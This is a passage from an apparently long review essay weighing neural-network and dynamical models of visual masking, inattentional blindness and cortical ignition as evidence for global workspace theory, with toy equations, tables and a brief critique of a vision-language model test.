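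A single network that accounts for detection, confidence and felt duration is more useful than one that accounts for detection alone. But the researchers call the match to the brain recordings qualitative, and their abstract gives no fit statistics. The abstract lists biological constraints on the network but doesn't describe a training procedure, so it is unclear how much adjustment the match required. The researchers had also not yet tested the alternative models they planned to compare with the network. The confidence result may not be specific to perception, since Berlemont et al. (2020) link confidence to the nonlinear dynamics of an ordinary decision network. The task also had no masks, so the network matches a threshold for faint stimuli rather than a masking curve.

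### Inhibition that the target can block

Francis (2000), in *Quantitative theories of metacontrast masking*, showed mathematically that a large class of neurally plausible systems robustly produces the U-shaped curve, which once seemed to require a special mechanism. He analysed four published models and found that all of them produce the curve through what he called mask blocking, in which a strong internal representation of the target keeps the mask from having its effect. Francis and Cho identify models of this kind by Weisstein, Bridgeman, Anbar and Anbar, and Francis himself.

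A toy version, much simpler than any of these, shows how it works. Let the target's signal start at strength T and fade with time, so that a fraction u = e^(−SOA/50) remains when the mask arrives. The mask sends inhibition of strength M, and the target's signal cancels as much of it as it can. Assume also that u is the share of the target's processing that is still unfinished and can still be harmed. The damage is then

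damage = (M − Tu) × u,

or zero when Tu is larger than M. Set T to 10. A mask with M = 8 does no damage at an SOA of zero, because the fresh target signal cancels all of it. The damage peaks at 1.6 when the SOA is 46 milliseconds and falls to 0.4 by 150 milliseconds, when there is little processing left to disrupt. Visibility therefore follows a U. A mask with M = 30 does 20 units of damage at an SOA of zero, 10.4 at 46 milliseconds and 1.5 at 150, so visibility rises steadily. In this toy, any mask weaker than 2T gives a U and any stronger one gives a rising curve.

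One mechanism can thus produce both shapes, but it makes a risky prediction. Increasing M increases the damage at every SOA, so for a given target, a mask that produces a rising curve should impair people at every SOA at least as much as one that produces a U-shaped curve. Francis and Michael Herzog found in 2004 that all four published models imply this.

People do not behave that way. Francis and Cho tested every pairing of four kinds of target with five kinds of mask, at five SOAs from 0 to 94 milliseconds. Three practised observers completed 10,000 trials each, reporting which of four items differed from the rest. Some of the rising curves crossed the U-shaped ones. Four of the five masks gave a rising curve with some targets and a U-shaped curve with others, so the shape depends on the target as well as the mask.

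How the target and mask looked together predicted the shape of the masking curve. At very short SOAs people see the two as a single picture. Francis and Cho measured how well the odd item stood out in that picture by showing it to the same three observers without a time limit and asking whether it contained an odd item. The slower an observer was to find it, the less accurate that observer was in the masking task at an SOA of zero, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.90. The correlation weakened as the SOA grew. If the merged picture hides the target, accuracy starts low and can only rise, but if the target is easy to find, accuracy starts high, drops when the two images separate and the mask begins to interfere, and then recovers.

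This result counts against several models on both sides. A model that represents the target by one number and the mask by another cannot determine whether the two images hide each other, and Francis and Cho list the model by Di Lollo and colleagues, described below, as having this problem. The 2005 workspace network has it too, because it represents each stimulus as just a column of neurons. To pass this test, a model will need to represent space and have some way to recognise objects.

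Inhibition models have passed another test, however. In 1997 Francis simulated a neural network of visual perception and found that, for a mask of fixed duration, changing the duration of the target hardly altered the blank gap at which masking was strongest. The SOA of strongest masking should therefore be

worst SOA = T + f(M),

where T is now the duration of the target and f(M) depends on the duration of the mask. Francis and colleagues tested this on 145 students with twelve combinations of durations. Every combination gave a U, and the data favoured the predicted rule over two rivals, one based on the SOA alone and one based on when the two stimuli end. The network contained nothing that its designers called a workspace, and the prediction came before this experiment.

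### Feedback that arrives to find only the mask

Mask blocking depends on inhibition triggered by the mask. In *Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events*, Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) studied a form of masking that is hard to explain by such inhibition. Di Lollo, Bischof and Dixon had reported it in 1993. The target and the mask appear together, and the mask stays on the screen after the target disappears. The mask can be four small dots around the target, too far away and too slight to inhibit it much.

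In one of their experiments, nine students saw one, eight or sixteen rings for 45 milliseconds and had to say whether the ring inside the four dots had a vertical bar. The dots did not reduce accuracy when there was only one ring, however long they stayed on screen, but with eight or sixteen rings, accuracy fell the longer the dots stayed, and the space between them looked empty. The effect was weaker when the bar made the target stand out from the other rings, and when the dots appeared beforehand and showed people where to look.

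The researchers' explanation is that vision works in loops. Signals travel up to a higher area that recognises patterns, which sends its best guess back down for comparison with what is now in front of the eyes. If the target has vanished and the dots remain, the guess no longer matches, and the dots alone replace the target with dots. In the model, each signal (target, mask or noise) has a strength P in the pattern layer, which is updated on every loop:

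P = W + 0.025 × I.

Here I is the current input and W is the previous content of the pattern layer, rescaled to a constant total strength. Each loop lasts 13 milliseconds. The chance of seeing the target depends on its share of the total energy,

P(target)² / [P(target)² + P(mask)² + P(noise)²],

at the moment when attention reaches it. The target and mask inputs have equal strength while visible, and the noise is 0.4 times as strong. The target's share is therefore 1/(1 + 1 + 0.16), or 46%, while both are on screen. If the mask stays on for 180 milliseconds after the target has gone, the equations bring this down to about a quarter. If the mask disappears with the target, the share is still about 42% at the same point.

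The number of rings matters because attention takes longer to find the target among more items. For unpractised observers, the best-fitting search time was about 35 milliseconds per item. With a single ring, attention reaches the target before the 45-millisecond display has ended, while with sixteen it takes more than half a second. Di Lollo and colleagues applied the model to five experiments, adjusting the search time and an overall scaling factor for each, and it accounted for 78% to 98% of the variance. As expected, the fitted search times were shorter for practised observers, and shorter still when the target stood out.

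This model has recurrence but no ignition. The target's share of energy declines smoothly on every loop, with no threshold above which it sustains itself. The feedback runs between neighbouring visual areas, not from a workspace at the front of the brain.

Even the recurrence may be unnecessary. In *Comment on "Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events"*, Francis and Hermens (2002) showed in computer simulations that many existing masking models could reproduce these data without re-entrant processing if extra items were treated as strengthening the mask. Of the three models they simulated, only Weisstein's is strictly feedforward. In *Object Substitution Without Reentry?*, Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2002) called the assumption of a stronger mask arbitrary. They argued that attention spreads over degrees of visual angle, so it could not strengthen the dots without also strengthening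 a target a sixth of a degree away. They added that the lingering mask works in dark-adapted viewers, for whom the inhibition between contours in Weisstein's model should be weak or absent.

The objection about darkness is stronger because it concerns data that Weisstein's model gets wrong. Di Lollo and colleagues also argue that re-entry should be the default assumption because the brain is full of feedback connections, but the presence of those connections doesn't show that the masking effect requires them. The effect of extra items is also open to question. Agaoglu (2015), a doctoral dissertation, cites evidence that ceiling and floor effects distorted earlier studies that found interactions between masking and attention. If people are nearly perfect with one ring, a mask could weaken the target without lowering their score.

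Partly hidden objects provide better evidence for recurrence. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) reports that backward masks impair recognition of these objects more than recognition of whole ones, particularly at short SOAs. A natural explanation is that the brain needs extra rounds of processing to fill in the missing parts, and the mask interrupts this processing. Masks can also disrupt feedforward processing, but only at much shorter SOAs than these.

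*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) tested the explanation in a network. The researchers added recurrent connections to an upper layer of AlexNet, a feedforward network that recognises images. They showed it partly visible objects, then fed in the mask's features after a set number of time steps. The network identified 58% of the objects when the mask came after 256 steps, but only 37% when it came after two. The researchers described the agreement with people as qualitative, since nobody knows how many milliseconds a step represents. The output also combines the object with the mask, so some of the loss may come from mixing the two images rather than from interrupting the recurrent computation. Still, the network shows that a mask can disrupt local recurrence in a system that only classifies pictures.

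### Weaker signals and stricter reports

In inattentional blindness, people miss an object that is neither masked nor flashed. Signal detection theory explains a missed object with two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average internal signal when the object is present and when it is absent, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The criterion is the level the signal must exceed before the person reports seeing the object.

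Suppose that an attended object has a d′ of 2 and that people say "yes" to any signal above 1. They report the object 84% of the time and falsely report one 16% of the time. Inattention can bring the reports down to 50%, about the rate for the gorilla, in either of two ways:

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Reports when present | False reports when absent | Correct when choosing between two options |
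|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| Inattention weakens the signal | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| Inattention makes people stricter | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 92% |

Experimenters can use false reports and forced choices, but not the rate of noticing alone, to distinguish reduced sensitivity from a stricter criterion for reporting. If people who deny seeing an object can still pick its colour or position as accurately as people who attended to it, inattention has changed what they are willing to report, not what they took in. Young's 2024 report that people who miss an object may retain some awareness of it is at least partly consistent with a stricter criterion. Because each person gets only one surprise trial, experimenters have to estimate sensitivity and criterion from groups, including a group that saw no unexpected object.

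Sensitivity and criterion may also change together. In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) trained a network by reward alone to detect a small rotation in one of four striped patches. A cue indicated where the change was likely to happen. When the cue had always been reliable in training, the network detected about 50% of 10-degree changes at the cued position but only about 15% of them elsewhere. Directly altering the network's attention at the moment of the change affected both sensitivity and criterion, in ways that depended on the cue and the location. The network has memory and feedback, but it is not a model of the gorilla film, because it was trained to expect and detect changes.

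That difference matters. *Jurassic Mark* (2021), which tested whether people notice a dinosaur hidden in a chart, points out that people in a visual search know what to look for, whereas the critical item in inattentional blindness takes them by surprise. An active-inference model by Whyte and Smith, published in 2021 as *The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace*, has a place for this. In active inference, the brain holds beliefs about the causes of its sensations and updates them by an approximation to Bayes' rule. Attention sets the precision of the evidence, meaning how heavily the evidence counts. Whyte and Smith's model has a fast lower level that identifies the stimulus and a slower upper level whose beliefs guide report. In simplified form,

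odds after = odds before × L^π,

where L is how strongly the evidence favours the object and π is the precision. Suppose that people give an unexpected object odds of 1 to 99, and that the evidence favours it by 1,000 to 1. At full precision (π = 1), they become 91% confident that it is there. At half precision, they reach only 24%. Had they considered the object as likely as not beforehand, half precision would still have made them 97% confident.

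Whyte and Smith reported that their simulations reproduced both behaviour and brain responses from earlier experiments on inattentional blindness. A low weight on the evidence was enough to produce the blindness, whereas in Dehaene and Changeux's model an unrelated train of thought had to occupy the workspace. Whyte and Smith kept the workspace architecture, so their model is an alternative only to the idea that spontaneous activity blocks access.

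Long exposures are hard for this model to explain, as they are for blocking. Each independent glimpse should multiply the odds again, so over nine seconds even weak evidence should overcome the initial doubt. Yet *Jurassic Mark* cites a study in which people who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as people who saw it. The model can explain this only if precision stays very low throughout or successive glimpses add almost nothing.

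*The interplay of attention and consciousness in visual search, attentional blink and working memory consolidation* (Raffone, Srinivasan and van Leeuwen, 2014) extends the workspace model by adding a visual attentional workspace between early vision and the global workspace, controlled by "executive routers". On this account, routers set for white shirts would keep passing on the players in white, but not the gorilla, for as long as the counting lasts. This explains a prolonged failure to notice the gorilla better than a series of random ignitions does. It also fits the finding that people more readily notice an unexpected object that resembles what they are attending to. Raffone and colleagues say that their theory reconciles all-or-none with graded awareness, which makes it compatible with more results but also harder to refute.

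### Unexpected objects and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also fail to mention conspicuous objects. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a test on 12 medical images of the chest, each with a clearly visible, out-of-place object pasted over the lung. The test was based on an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which expert radiologists looked directly at an anomalous object without reporting it, as recounted in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026).

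Four models received each image with an instruction either to count the pairs of ribs carefully or to describe everything they could see, including anything unexpected or artificial. Two judges, who agreed closely, decided whether each of 375 answers mentioned the object. All four models mentioned it less often when counting. A model that had described its count in detail without mentioning the object would flag "an artificial object" in the same image when asked to describe everything.

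The results with the open instruction show that the models could report the object, but not that counting made them blind to it. The models were asked to count ribs, not to list foreign objects, and a person who noticed the object might also have answered only the question. The closest equivalent to the gorilla experiments would be to ask a model, after it had counted, whether it had seen anything else, without letting it process the image again.

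The comparison also does not show that the models' misses depend on load. The two instructions ask for different things, and one explicitly invites a report of anything unexpected. To test load, an experimenter would keep the request the same, make the counting harder, for example by adding more ribs or a second tally, and see whether the models missed the object more often, as people do. A model that missed the object equally often at every level of difficulty would be following its instructions rather than running out of capacity.

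### Which features need what

According to the unfolding argument, recurrence is never strictly necessary for behaviour, so it is more useful to ask whether the simplest model that produces a feature has recurrence or limited capacity.

| Feature in people | Simplest mechanism | Recurrence | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking curve that rises in an S | Evidence adds up until the mask arrives | Only to hold a running total, if at all | No |
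| U-shaped masking curve | The target's signal blocks the mask's inhibition | No, as Weisstein's model is feedforward | No |
| Lingering dots that mask more when there are more items | Feedback finds only the mask when attention arrives late | Disputed | Yes |
| Masks that harm partial objects more than whole ones | The mask interrupts the filling-in of missing parts | Probably | No |
| Missing an unexpected object | Weaker signal or stricter criterion | No | No |
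| More misses when the main task is harder | Tasks share a limited supply of attention | No | Yes |
| More noticing of objects that resemble attended ones | Attended features carry more weight | No | No |

Capacity limits are easier to defend than recurrence, because without them it is hard to explain why extra items or a harder counting task should matter. But none of these features requires a workspace that holds one thing at a time. In the model by Di Lollo and colleagues, the limit is the time attention needs for each additional item, about 35 milliseconds.

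## Ignition in cortical models and in very simple circuits

A feedforward network can copy a person's answers, but ignition is a pattern of activity inside the brain, so claims about it can be tested with recordings. This makes ignition a better candidate than a masking curve for a signature that only a workspace would produce. However, many kinds of feedback loops, even a single artificial unit connected to itself, can suddenly become active and then sustain their own activity.

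### One unit that excites itself

Let r be the unit's firing rate, as a fraction of its maximum. The unit receives an input I from outside, plus its own output multiplied by a weight w. Its rate settles when

r = f(wr + I), where f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 1)/0.1)).

The function f is S-shaped. It equals 0.5 when the total input is 1, and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the total input increases from 0.78 to 1.22.

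Whether the unit stays at a given rate depends on what comes back around the loop after a small disturbance. If r rises by a small amount d, the unit's input rises by wd. The slope of f at rate r is 10r(1 − r), so the output rises by

10 × w × r(1 − r) × d.

The number multiplying d is the loop gain. The disturbance grows if the loop gain is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1, returning the unit to its old rate. Since r(1 − r) is at most 0.25, the loop gain is at most 2.5w, so it can exceed 1 only if w is greater than 0.4. When w is below 0.4, r − f(wr + I) rises steadily with r and equals zero at exactly one rate, so the unit has one stable state for every input. When w is above 0.4, some inputs have three solutions: a low stable rate, a high stable rate, and an unstable rate between them that acts as a tipping point.

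Solving the equation for the input shows where the jumps occur:

I = 1 + 0.1 ln(r/(1 − r)) − wr.

With w = 0.8, the loop gain equals 1 where 8r(1 − r) = 1, which gives r = 0.146 at an input of 0.707 and r = 0.854 at an input of 0.493. If the input increases slowly from zero, the rate rises gradually to about 0.15. At an input of about 0.71, the low state disappears and the rate jumps to 0.99. The unit then stays on until the input falls below about 0.49, when its rate drops from 0.85 to less than 0.01.

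With w = 0.2, the rate rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9 as the input increases from 0.76 to 1.04, and follows the same path back as the input decreases. An experimenter who tested only a few widely spaced inputs could mistake this rise for a jump, but would find no delayed collapse when lowering the input.

The unit with w = 0.8 also has a threshold for brief stimuli. Suppose that the background input is 0.6, which allows stable rates of 0.02 and 0.98 with a tipping point at 0.5, and that the rate changes over time according to

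τ dr/dt = −r + f(wr + I),

where τ is a time constant. A stimulus that adds 0.2 to the input removes the low state, and the rate starts to climb. It takes about 2.2τ to pass 0.5. If the stimulus ends sooner, the rate falls back to 0.02, and if it ends later, the rate goes on to 0.98 and stays there. A stimulus twice as strong needs only about 0.8τ.

If τ is 20 milliseconds, the weaker stimulus has to last 45 milliseconds to switch the unit on, which is close to the masking threshold of 43.9 milliseconds that Del Cul and colleagues measured in people. This agreement is not evidence for the model, because τ was set to 20 only for convenience. With added noise, a stimulus near the critical duration switches the unit on in some trials and not in others, so the distribution of late activity across trials has two peaks.

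The unit therefore has a threshold, a jump, persistence and all-or-none trials, although it has no modules and sends its output to no other part of the network. A workspace theorist can fairly object that ignition is by definition also widespread, which one unit cannot be. But then the spread has to be what distinguishes a workspace from a simpler circuit, because any loop with enough gain produces the suddenness and persistence.

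### Loops between areas

Dehaene and Changeux called ignition "a high-level collective phenomenon" that depends critically on long-distance recurrent connections. Without top-down connections, activity in their 2005 network lasted only as long as the stimulus, as it did in an isolated column. In terms of the equations above, their isolated column had too little gain to ignite, and feedback from higher areas supplied the rest. A column with stronger internal excitation could have ignited without that feedback.

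Distance makes no difference to the mathematics. Take two units that excite each other with weight w and receive the same input I:

r₁ = f(wr₂ + I) and r₂ = f(wr₁ + I).

When the two rates are equal, both equations reduce to r = f(wr + I), so the pair has the same low and high states as the single unit. The two units could stand for parietal and frontal cortex. A longer connection between them would delay the signal but not change the possible steady rates.

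van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues, in *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), used a loop of this kind to explain recordings from monkeys. The monkeys stared at a point while a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a further 450 milliseconds, they looked at the circle's former location to report it, or at a grey dot to report that there had been nothing. They falsely reported a circle on about 5 to 10% of the trials without one.

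Van Vugt and colleagues recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, from V4, a later visual area, and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. For circles of the same contrast, they expressed activity on missed trials as a percentage of activity on detected trials. With the faintest circles, this was 46% in V1 and 14% in V4, so a large part of the signal was lost early. With the easiest circles, it was about 80% in V1 and 83% in V4, but 22% in prefrontal cortex. Easy circles that the monkeys missed evoked at least as much activity in the visual areas as faint ones that they reported. Only prefrontal activity separated reported from unreported circles at every contrast, presumably because of eye movement planning, according to van Vugt and colleagues.

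The researchers checked the route by stimulating V1 electrically, which makes a monkey see a spot of light. With weak currents, stimulation that the monkeys missed produced 16% as much activity in V4 as stimulation they detected. With the strongest currents, it produced 83% as much. Strong signals could evidently pass through V4 and still be lost later.

The model has one noisy variable for each of four cortical areas and one for the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex. Strong connections between the parietal and frontal areas keep activity going once it passes a threshold. This was enough to produce a realistic detection curve and activity much like the monkeys', with weaker stimuli lost at earlier stages. After ignition, feedback also slightly raised activity in the simulated V1 and V4 when the stimulus had gone, as in the recordings.

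A signal can thus be lost at different stages in the five-variable model but not in the single unit, which has no separate stages. The single unit does suggest a simple interpretation of another result. When the monkeys reported a circle that wasn't there, activity in all three areas was already higher before a circle could have appeared. Raising the unit's background input from 0.6 towards 0.71 has a similar effect, since noise can then push the unit over the tipping point without a stimulus.

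Even a small model can address anatomical questions that the single unit leaves open. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* describes a three-region network that reproduces a late wave of activity in mouse V1, which accompanies reports of a stimulus. The wave required prefrontal cortex, but prefrontal cortex acted only through posterior parietal cortex, which could still block the wave. This result complicates the common view that prefrontal cortex triggers ignition, although the loop may be arranged differently in mice and humans.

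### Why a real cortex is harder to ignite

Feedback is easy to control in one unit, but in a network with the connections of a real cortex, the gain that sustains a signal in one place can make activity grow out of control in another. *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model* (Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulation of 29 areas of the macaque cortex, with connection strengths taken from anatomical measurements.

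They delivered a pulse to V1 and measured the response in area 24c, at the top of the simulated hierarchy. With the excitatory coupling between areas set to 34, the signal weakened about 10,000-fold on the way. At 36, firing rates grew without limit. Removing the feedback connections made the transition smooth, but this didn't solve the problem because about half of the connections between areas in the anatomical data are feedback.

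Joglekar and colleagues instead strengthened excitation between areas and inhibition within each area together. Excitation then briefly boosts the signal before inhibition catches up. This improved transmission by roughly a factor of 100. A change of 100 spikes per second in V1 now changed the rate in area 24c by about 1, up from 0.006.

In their model, prefrontal cortex became active only if the input exceeded a threshold, which they describe as consistent with ignition. But a threshold is only one part of ignition, and later researchers point out that large-scale models of this generation did not reproduce the late, sustained activity seen in recordings. More recently, *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* tested transmission more directly by comparing a model of the marmoset cortex with recordings from an experiment that used light to stimulate one area. The model's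 peak responses across the cortex correlated with the recorded ones at 0.82, without additional tuning. This supports the model's account of how signals spread. Ignition requires that spread, but the cortex would need it even without ignition.

### A model of 40 cortical areas

The best reply to the single-unit example is *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), by Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene. They simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, each with two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons. Anatomists had measured the connections by injecting a tracer into one area and counting the labelled neurons in every other area that projects to it. The connection strengths span five orders of magnitude, so the modellers compressed the range to give the weaker connections some effect.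 They also scaled excitation by the number of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where most excitatory synapses sit.

The task resembles the one van Vugt and colleagues gave their monkeys. A weak current enters V1 for 50 milliseconds, and the model counts as having detected it if area 9/46d, in the prefrontal cortex, is still firing at more than 15 spikes per second at the end of the trial. Activity in V1 rises roughly in proportion to the stimulus and then fades, whether or not the model detects the stimulus. On detected trials, activity across much of the frontal and parietal cortex reaches an average of around 40 spikes per second at about 200 milliseconds. On missed trials, it returns to near baseline. The share of stimuli detected rises with stimulus strength along an S-shaped curve.

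To explain the jump, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. Before the stimulus, this circuit has two stable states, with excitation close to 0 and close to 0.5, and an unstable one at about 0.2. The stimulus removes the low state, so activity starts to climb at a speed that varies with the noise. When the stimulus ends, the low state returns. If activity has passed 0.2 by then, it continues to the high state; otherwise, it falls back to the low one. The researchers call this a dynamic bifurcation because the set of stable states changes during the trial. The single self-exciting unit goes through the same sequence without inhibition.

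Klatzmann and colleagues' own explanation of ignition therefore requires neither modules nor broadcast. Like the unit, the full model stays highly active until the trial ends or the researchers remove a weak background current that represents vigilance. In the 2005 network, activity ended after 200 to 300 milliseconds because the neurons adapted. Without a similar mechanism, the 40-area model cannot be expected to produce an attentional blink of the right length. Klatzmann and colleagues leave masking, the blink and binocular rivalry to future work.

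Klatzmann and colleagues simulated 100 trials of the full model at each of four stimulus strengths to see how the trials diverge. At every time step, they asked which of three descriptions best fitted the distribution of activity across trials: no effect of the stimulus, a single peak that shifts with stimulus strength, or two fixed peaks whose proportions change with it. The single peak fitted best at first, and the two peaks from about 100 milliseconds. A 2021 study by Sergent, who also worked on the model, and her colleagues found the split at about 250 milliseconds in people listening for faint sounds, even when they did not have to report anything.

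They also trained classifiers to distinguish detected from missed trials using the activity at one moment, then tested them at other moments. They left out area 9/46d because they had used its activity to define detection. Classifiers trained on activity between about 100 and 400 milliseconds worked throughout that period, so the pattern had become stable. Some classifiers trained on very early activity did worse than chance later, which means the pattern had partly reversed. Human recordings show a similar reversal. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because the ignited areas, on balance, inhibit the lower ones.

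The table sets the main results beside the simplest circuit that should be able to produce each of them.

| Result in the 40-area model | Simplest circuit that should also produce it |
|---|---|
| S-shaped detection curve | One noisy unit that excites itself |
| One peak across trials early on, then two | One noisy unit that excites itself |
| Graded, brief activity in V1 but all-or-none activity further on | Two units in a chain, only the second with strong self-excitation |
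| Early pattern that partly reverses later | A few areas with inhibitory feedback |
| About 17 particular areas that ignite, out of 40 | None without the wiring of the cortex |
| NMDA receptors' share of excitation falls from sensory to association areas | None without areas and receptor types |

The results in the first two rows most resemble the psychological signatures, but they give little support to a workspace. The fifth row is more informative. Klatzmann and colleagues fitted the model so that area 9/46d would have two stable states, but they did not choose the other areas that ignited with it, which followed from the measured connections and spine counts. A simulation of the resting human brain points in a similar direction. In *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues (2020) linked the tendency of regions to ignite to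 the densely connected core of the human wiring diagram.

A set of areas that ignite together is a better candidate for a workspace than a single unit, but igniting together does not show that they broadcast anything. Klatzmann and colleagues write that their model has the major characteristics of the global workspace, including sensory modules that compete to pass on information. In the simulations, however, every stimulus goes to the same group of neurons in V1, so there is no competition. The classifiers detect only whether the stimulus ignited the network, because there was no other stimulus to distinguish it from. No simulated process for language, memory or action uses the result.

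Other spiking models do include broadcast. *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons* (Chateau-Laurent, 2020) describes a 2008 model by Shanahan as having both competition and broadcast. Chateau-Laurent's own model uses a workspace to pass the result of one step to the next in a multi-step task, and it reproduces the pattern of people's response times. Such a task makes use of broadcast, unlike detecting a faint circle. Chateau-Laurent also describes a 2010 model by Zylberberg and colleagues that reproduces the attentional blink and has an all-or-none bottleneck for routing signals, although their paper does not mention workspace theory.

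### What the receptor measurements support

The connections in the 40-area model come from anatomy, but the anatomy does not show which receptors each connection uses. The model's AMPA receptors are fast, with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, and its NMDA receptors are slower, with a time constant of 60 milliseconds. Klatzmann and colleagues varied the proportions of the two receptors and the proportions of excitatory and inhibitory targets, separately for feedforward and feedback connections.

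In some networks, activity always returned to baseline after the stimulus. In others, the entire cortex stayed active, including the sensory areas. Only some settings gave the pattern seen in experiments, with brief activity in sensory areas and sustained activity in association areas. This pattern required feedforward signals to act mainly on excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors, and feedback to reach both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors. A separate search for settings that ignited the network within a realistic 130 to 200 milliseconds led to much the same combinations. However, the model has no conduction delays along axons, so its timing may be right partly because other settings compensate for the missing delays.

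The share of local excitation carried by NMDA receptors within each area also mattered. At 20%, ignited areas fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second. At 80%, they fired at 40 spikes per second, and at 100% the high state disappeared.

With these settings, the NMDA share of excitation in the model falls from sensory to association areas because the lower areas receive so much feedback. The correlation between an area's NMDA share and its position in the hierarchy is −0.71. The decline surprised researchers who thought of NMDA receptors mainly as a means of holding information in prefrontal cortex. In the networks with the other two kinds of behaviour, the share rises instead.

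To check this, Klatzmann and colleagues used receptor measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex, made by autoradiography, in which thin slices of brain are soaked in a radioactive substance that binds to one type of receptor. AMPA and NMDA receptors both become more numerous per neuron higher in the hierarchy, but the NMDA share falls (its correlation with hierarchical position is −0.81). They then adjusted the local receptor proportions in their model to match these measurements, apart from a constant shift, and association areas still ignited.

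The single unit could not have produced this result, and the modellers could have been wrong about the direction. Still, the test was less severe than it looks, because human studies published in 2017 and 2021 had already found a falling NMDA share, as Klatzmann and colleagues acknowledge. The macaque measurements appeared in 2023, in a paper by an overlapping group of researchers. The modelling paper had been submitted in 2022 but not yet published, so it is unclear from the dates whether the modellers knew the answer when they chose their settings.

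Suppose they did not. If a rival theory gives the NMDA share an even chance of rising or falling, and the ignition model makes a fall certain, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. The ratio would be higher against a theory that predicted a rise, and close to 1 against the prediction of someone who had already read the human studies and expected monkeys to be similar.

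The measurements make a claim about dynamics more probable, that the cortex has the receptors needed for association areas to ignite while sensory areas settle down. They don't help settle whether ignition is conscious access. Two theorists could agree that the cortex ignites in this way, while one thinks ignition is conscious access and the other thinks it is a step in holding information or preparing a response. Both would expect the same receptors, so the measurements have a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views.

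Working memory is a plausible candidate for the second theorist's view. Klatzmann and colleagues built their model from an earlier model of working memory spread over 30 areas, and they suggest that working memory and conscious access share a mechanism. They also write that their account of the activity would still stand if ignition turned out not to be a signature of conscious access.

They add that disproving their receptor mechanism would not disprove workspace theory. If that is right, passing this test is only weak evidence for the theory, because failing it would have done little to refute the theory.

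The model implies that the NMDA share should be lowest at feedforward connections between areas, higher at feedback connections, and highest at connections within an area. Klatzmann and colleagues know of no study that has measured all three. Such a measurement would be a harder test of the dynamics because it could distinguish their mechanism from others that also produce a falling NMDA share overall, though it too would address how the cortex ignites rather than what ignition is for.

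### Damaged networks and a sleeping pill

Some researchers now use ignition to study recovery from brain injury. In disorders of consciousness, injury disturbs wakefulness and awareness. An estimated 5 to 7% of patients with these disorders respond to zolpidem, even though it is a sleeping pill that strengthens inhibition. In *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (2026), Achilli, Cautru and colleagues, including Changeux, offer an explanation based on a small spiking network.

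The network has 149 neurons. Four represent a digit from 0 to 3, one gives the response, and the other 144 (116 excitatory and 28 inhibitory) form four columns. A digit appears for 150 milliseconds. After a gap of 150 to 250 milliseconds, the network must respond if the digit was even. It learns by strengthening or weakening connections according to the timing of spikes. Achilli and colleagues interpret sustained activity in the appropriate column as ignition and reverberation.

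They then silenced some of the neurons. With 24 of its 28 inhibitory neurons silenced at scattered locations, the network scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Columns that should have taken turns had become active together. Making the remaining inhibitory connections 70% stronger raised the score to 0.73. When 20 neighbouring inhibitory neurons were silenced, strengthening the remaining inhibitory connections by 10% brought the score to 0.68. Stronger inhibition did not substantially help networks that had lost many excitatory neurons, which would explain why zolpidem helps so few patients.

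The evidence for these two rescues is weak. Their p-values, 0.015 and 0.048, are above the cut-off of 0.0045, which corrects for testing many doses. The improvements that did meet the cut-off left the network only slightly above chance. In further simulations with different proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the result for scattered damage held up better than the one for concentrated damage.

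Achilli and colleagues also measured the branching ratio, roughly the number of further spikes that each spike sets off. It is similar to loop gain in the single unit, because activity dies out below 1 and grows above it. The intact network had a ratio of 0.988. Losing 18 inhibitory neurons raised it by 0.007 and increased firing by about 20 spikes per second. Since researchers can estimate the ratio from scalp recordings, Achilli and colleagues propose using it to help predict which patients will respond to drugs that strengthen inhibition.

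Excitatory connections in this network stay within a column, and only inhibition reaches across the network. Changeux and Dehaene argued in 2005 that ignition depends on long-distance excitation, so the term now also covers a local loop winning a competition, which is closer to the single self-exciting unit than to a cortex-wide event. Achilli and colleagues warn against equating the task score with clinical scales of arousal and awareness. If scalp recordings did predict who responds to zolpidem, doctors would have a useful test. That result would also support the idea that these patients lack inhibition, whether or not the missing inhibition had been serving a workspace.

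## Ignition-like transitions in language models

Most of the networks described so far show the signatures because researchers built them to. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to act as an assistant, without adjusting it to reproduce a masking curve. If it still shows abrupt, all-or-none transitions, tuning cannot explain the match. But researchers still choose where in the model to look for a transition and what to count as one, and the result depends heavily on those choices.

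### Finding what a model is ready to say

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list, called the residual stream, at first encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. During this pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so no layer can influence an earlier one.

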